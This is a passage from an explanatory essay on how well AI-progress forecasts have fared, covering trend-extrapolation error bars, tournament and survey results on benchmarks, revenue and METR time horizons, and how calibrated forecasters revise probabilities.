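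This is probably the most useful of the methods for everyday forecasts. It includes the error from a wrong formula without requiring anyone to think of the right one. But it assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones. The particle-physics forecasts accurate to within 1% at up to 113 times the compute justify a narrow range for another system of that kind, but not for a language model trained by a new method. No cut-off test run before September 2024 could have included the jump that came with reasoning systems.

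Forecasters can now include that jump in their error bars by fitting the formula to only the earlier systems and measuring how far its predictions miss the later ones. The resulting interval allows for another jump of about the same size. It is much harder to estimate how often such jumps happen, because so few have been observed.

### How well people have done

Human forecasters can allow for changes that no formula includes, so their ranges might be better. We can find out only by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

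In a 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) made long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those forecasts with the results three years later. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

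Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the rule. The comparison somewhat favors the rule because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

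One-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of experts or the public. OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, which raised two of the starting scores:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
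|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

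The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, though some were too high and others too low. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that revenue grew about 4.8-fold even from the correct figure, while many forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

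The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The survey opened on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Reaching the experts' 3.4 hours by December would have required a doubling about every seven months. That was METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, but by the time of the survey there was good evidence of a faster one.

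Surveys also let us apply the variance rule to people instead of formulas. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own answers and disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation. One expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the variance and should typically be about 1.4 times as wide. Even the wider range can be too narrow if all the experts share an assumption, such as an outdated growth rate.

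The same people's forecasts can also differ greatly depending on whether a formula is used. Hadshar took the 2022 tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress and put them into an Epoch AI formula that estimates when AI will push world economic growth above 15% a year. With the superforecasters' numbers, the formula gave a 53% chance by 2070, but they had said 3.75% when asked directly. For experts, the formula gave 65%, compared with 16% when asked directly. With Epoch AI's own numbers, the formula gave 76%, so changing the inputs made much less difference than replacing the formula with direct judgement.

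Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are unusually easy to check, because many of them came with ranges or probabilities. In January, she published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By March she had abandoned it because it looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and she guessed on the same blog that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her January median. The tasks had changed, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better, but her original range of 15 to 40 hours was wide enough to include the measurement.

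Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August. AI systems had finished three of the easier tasks, or probably had: completing a Pokémon game, solving the hardest Olympiad problem and, less certainly, writing a passable visual novel. They seemed to have managed only one of the harder tasks, publishable mathematics, and were still far from planning a wedding. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities look reasonable so far, although ten tasks are too few to tell 80% from 60%.

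Forecasts of more distant events have changed direction repeatedly. During 2025, ryan_greenblatt cut their estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later raised a 15% estimate for the same date to just under 30%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster moved their median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months.

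Such reversals are compatible with good forecasting. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes, including the final move to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a starting value of 25%, that is about 0.19. A fall from 25% to 15% followed by a rise to 30% contributes only about 0.03 to that sum. A probability that stayed the same until the last moment would be more suspicious, since it would mean years of new evidence had made no difference.
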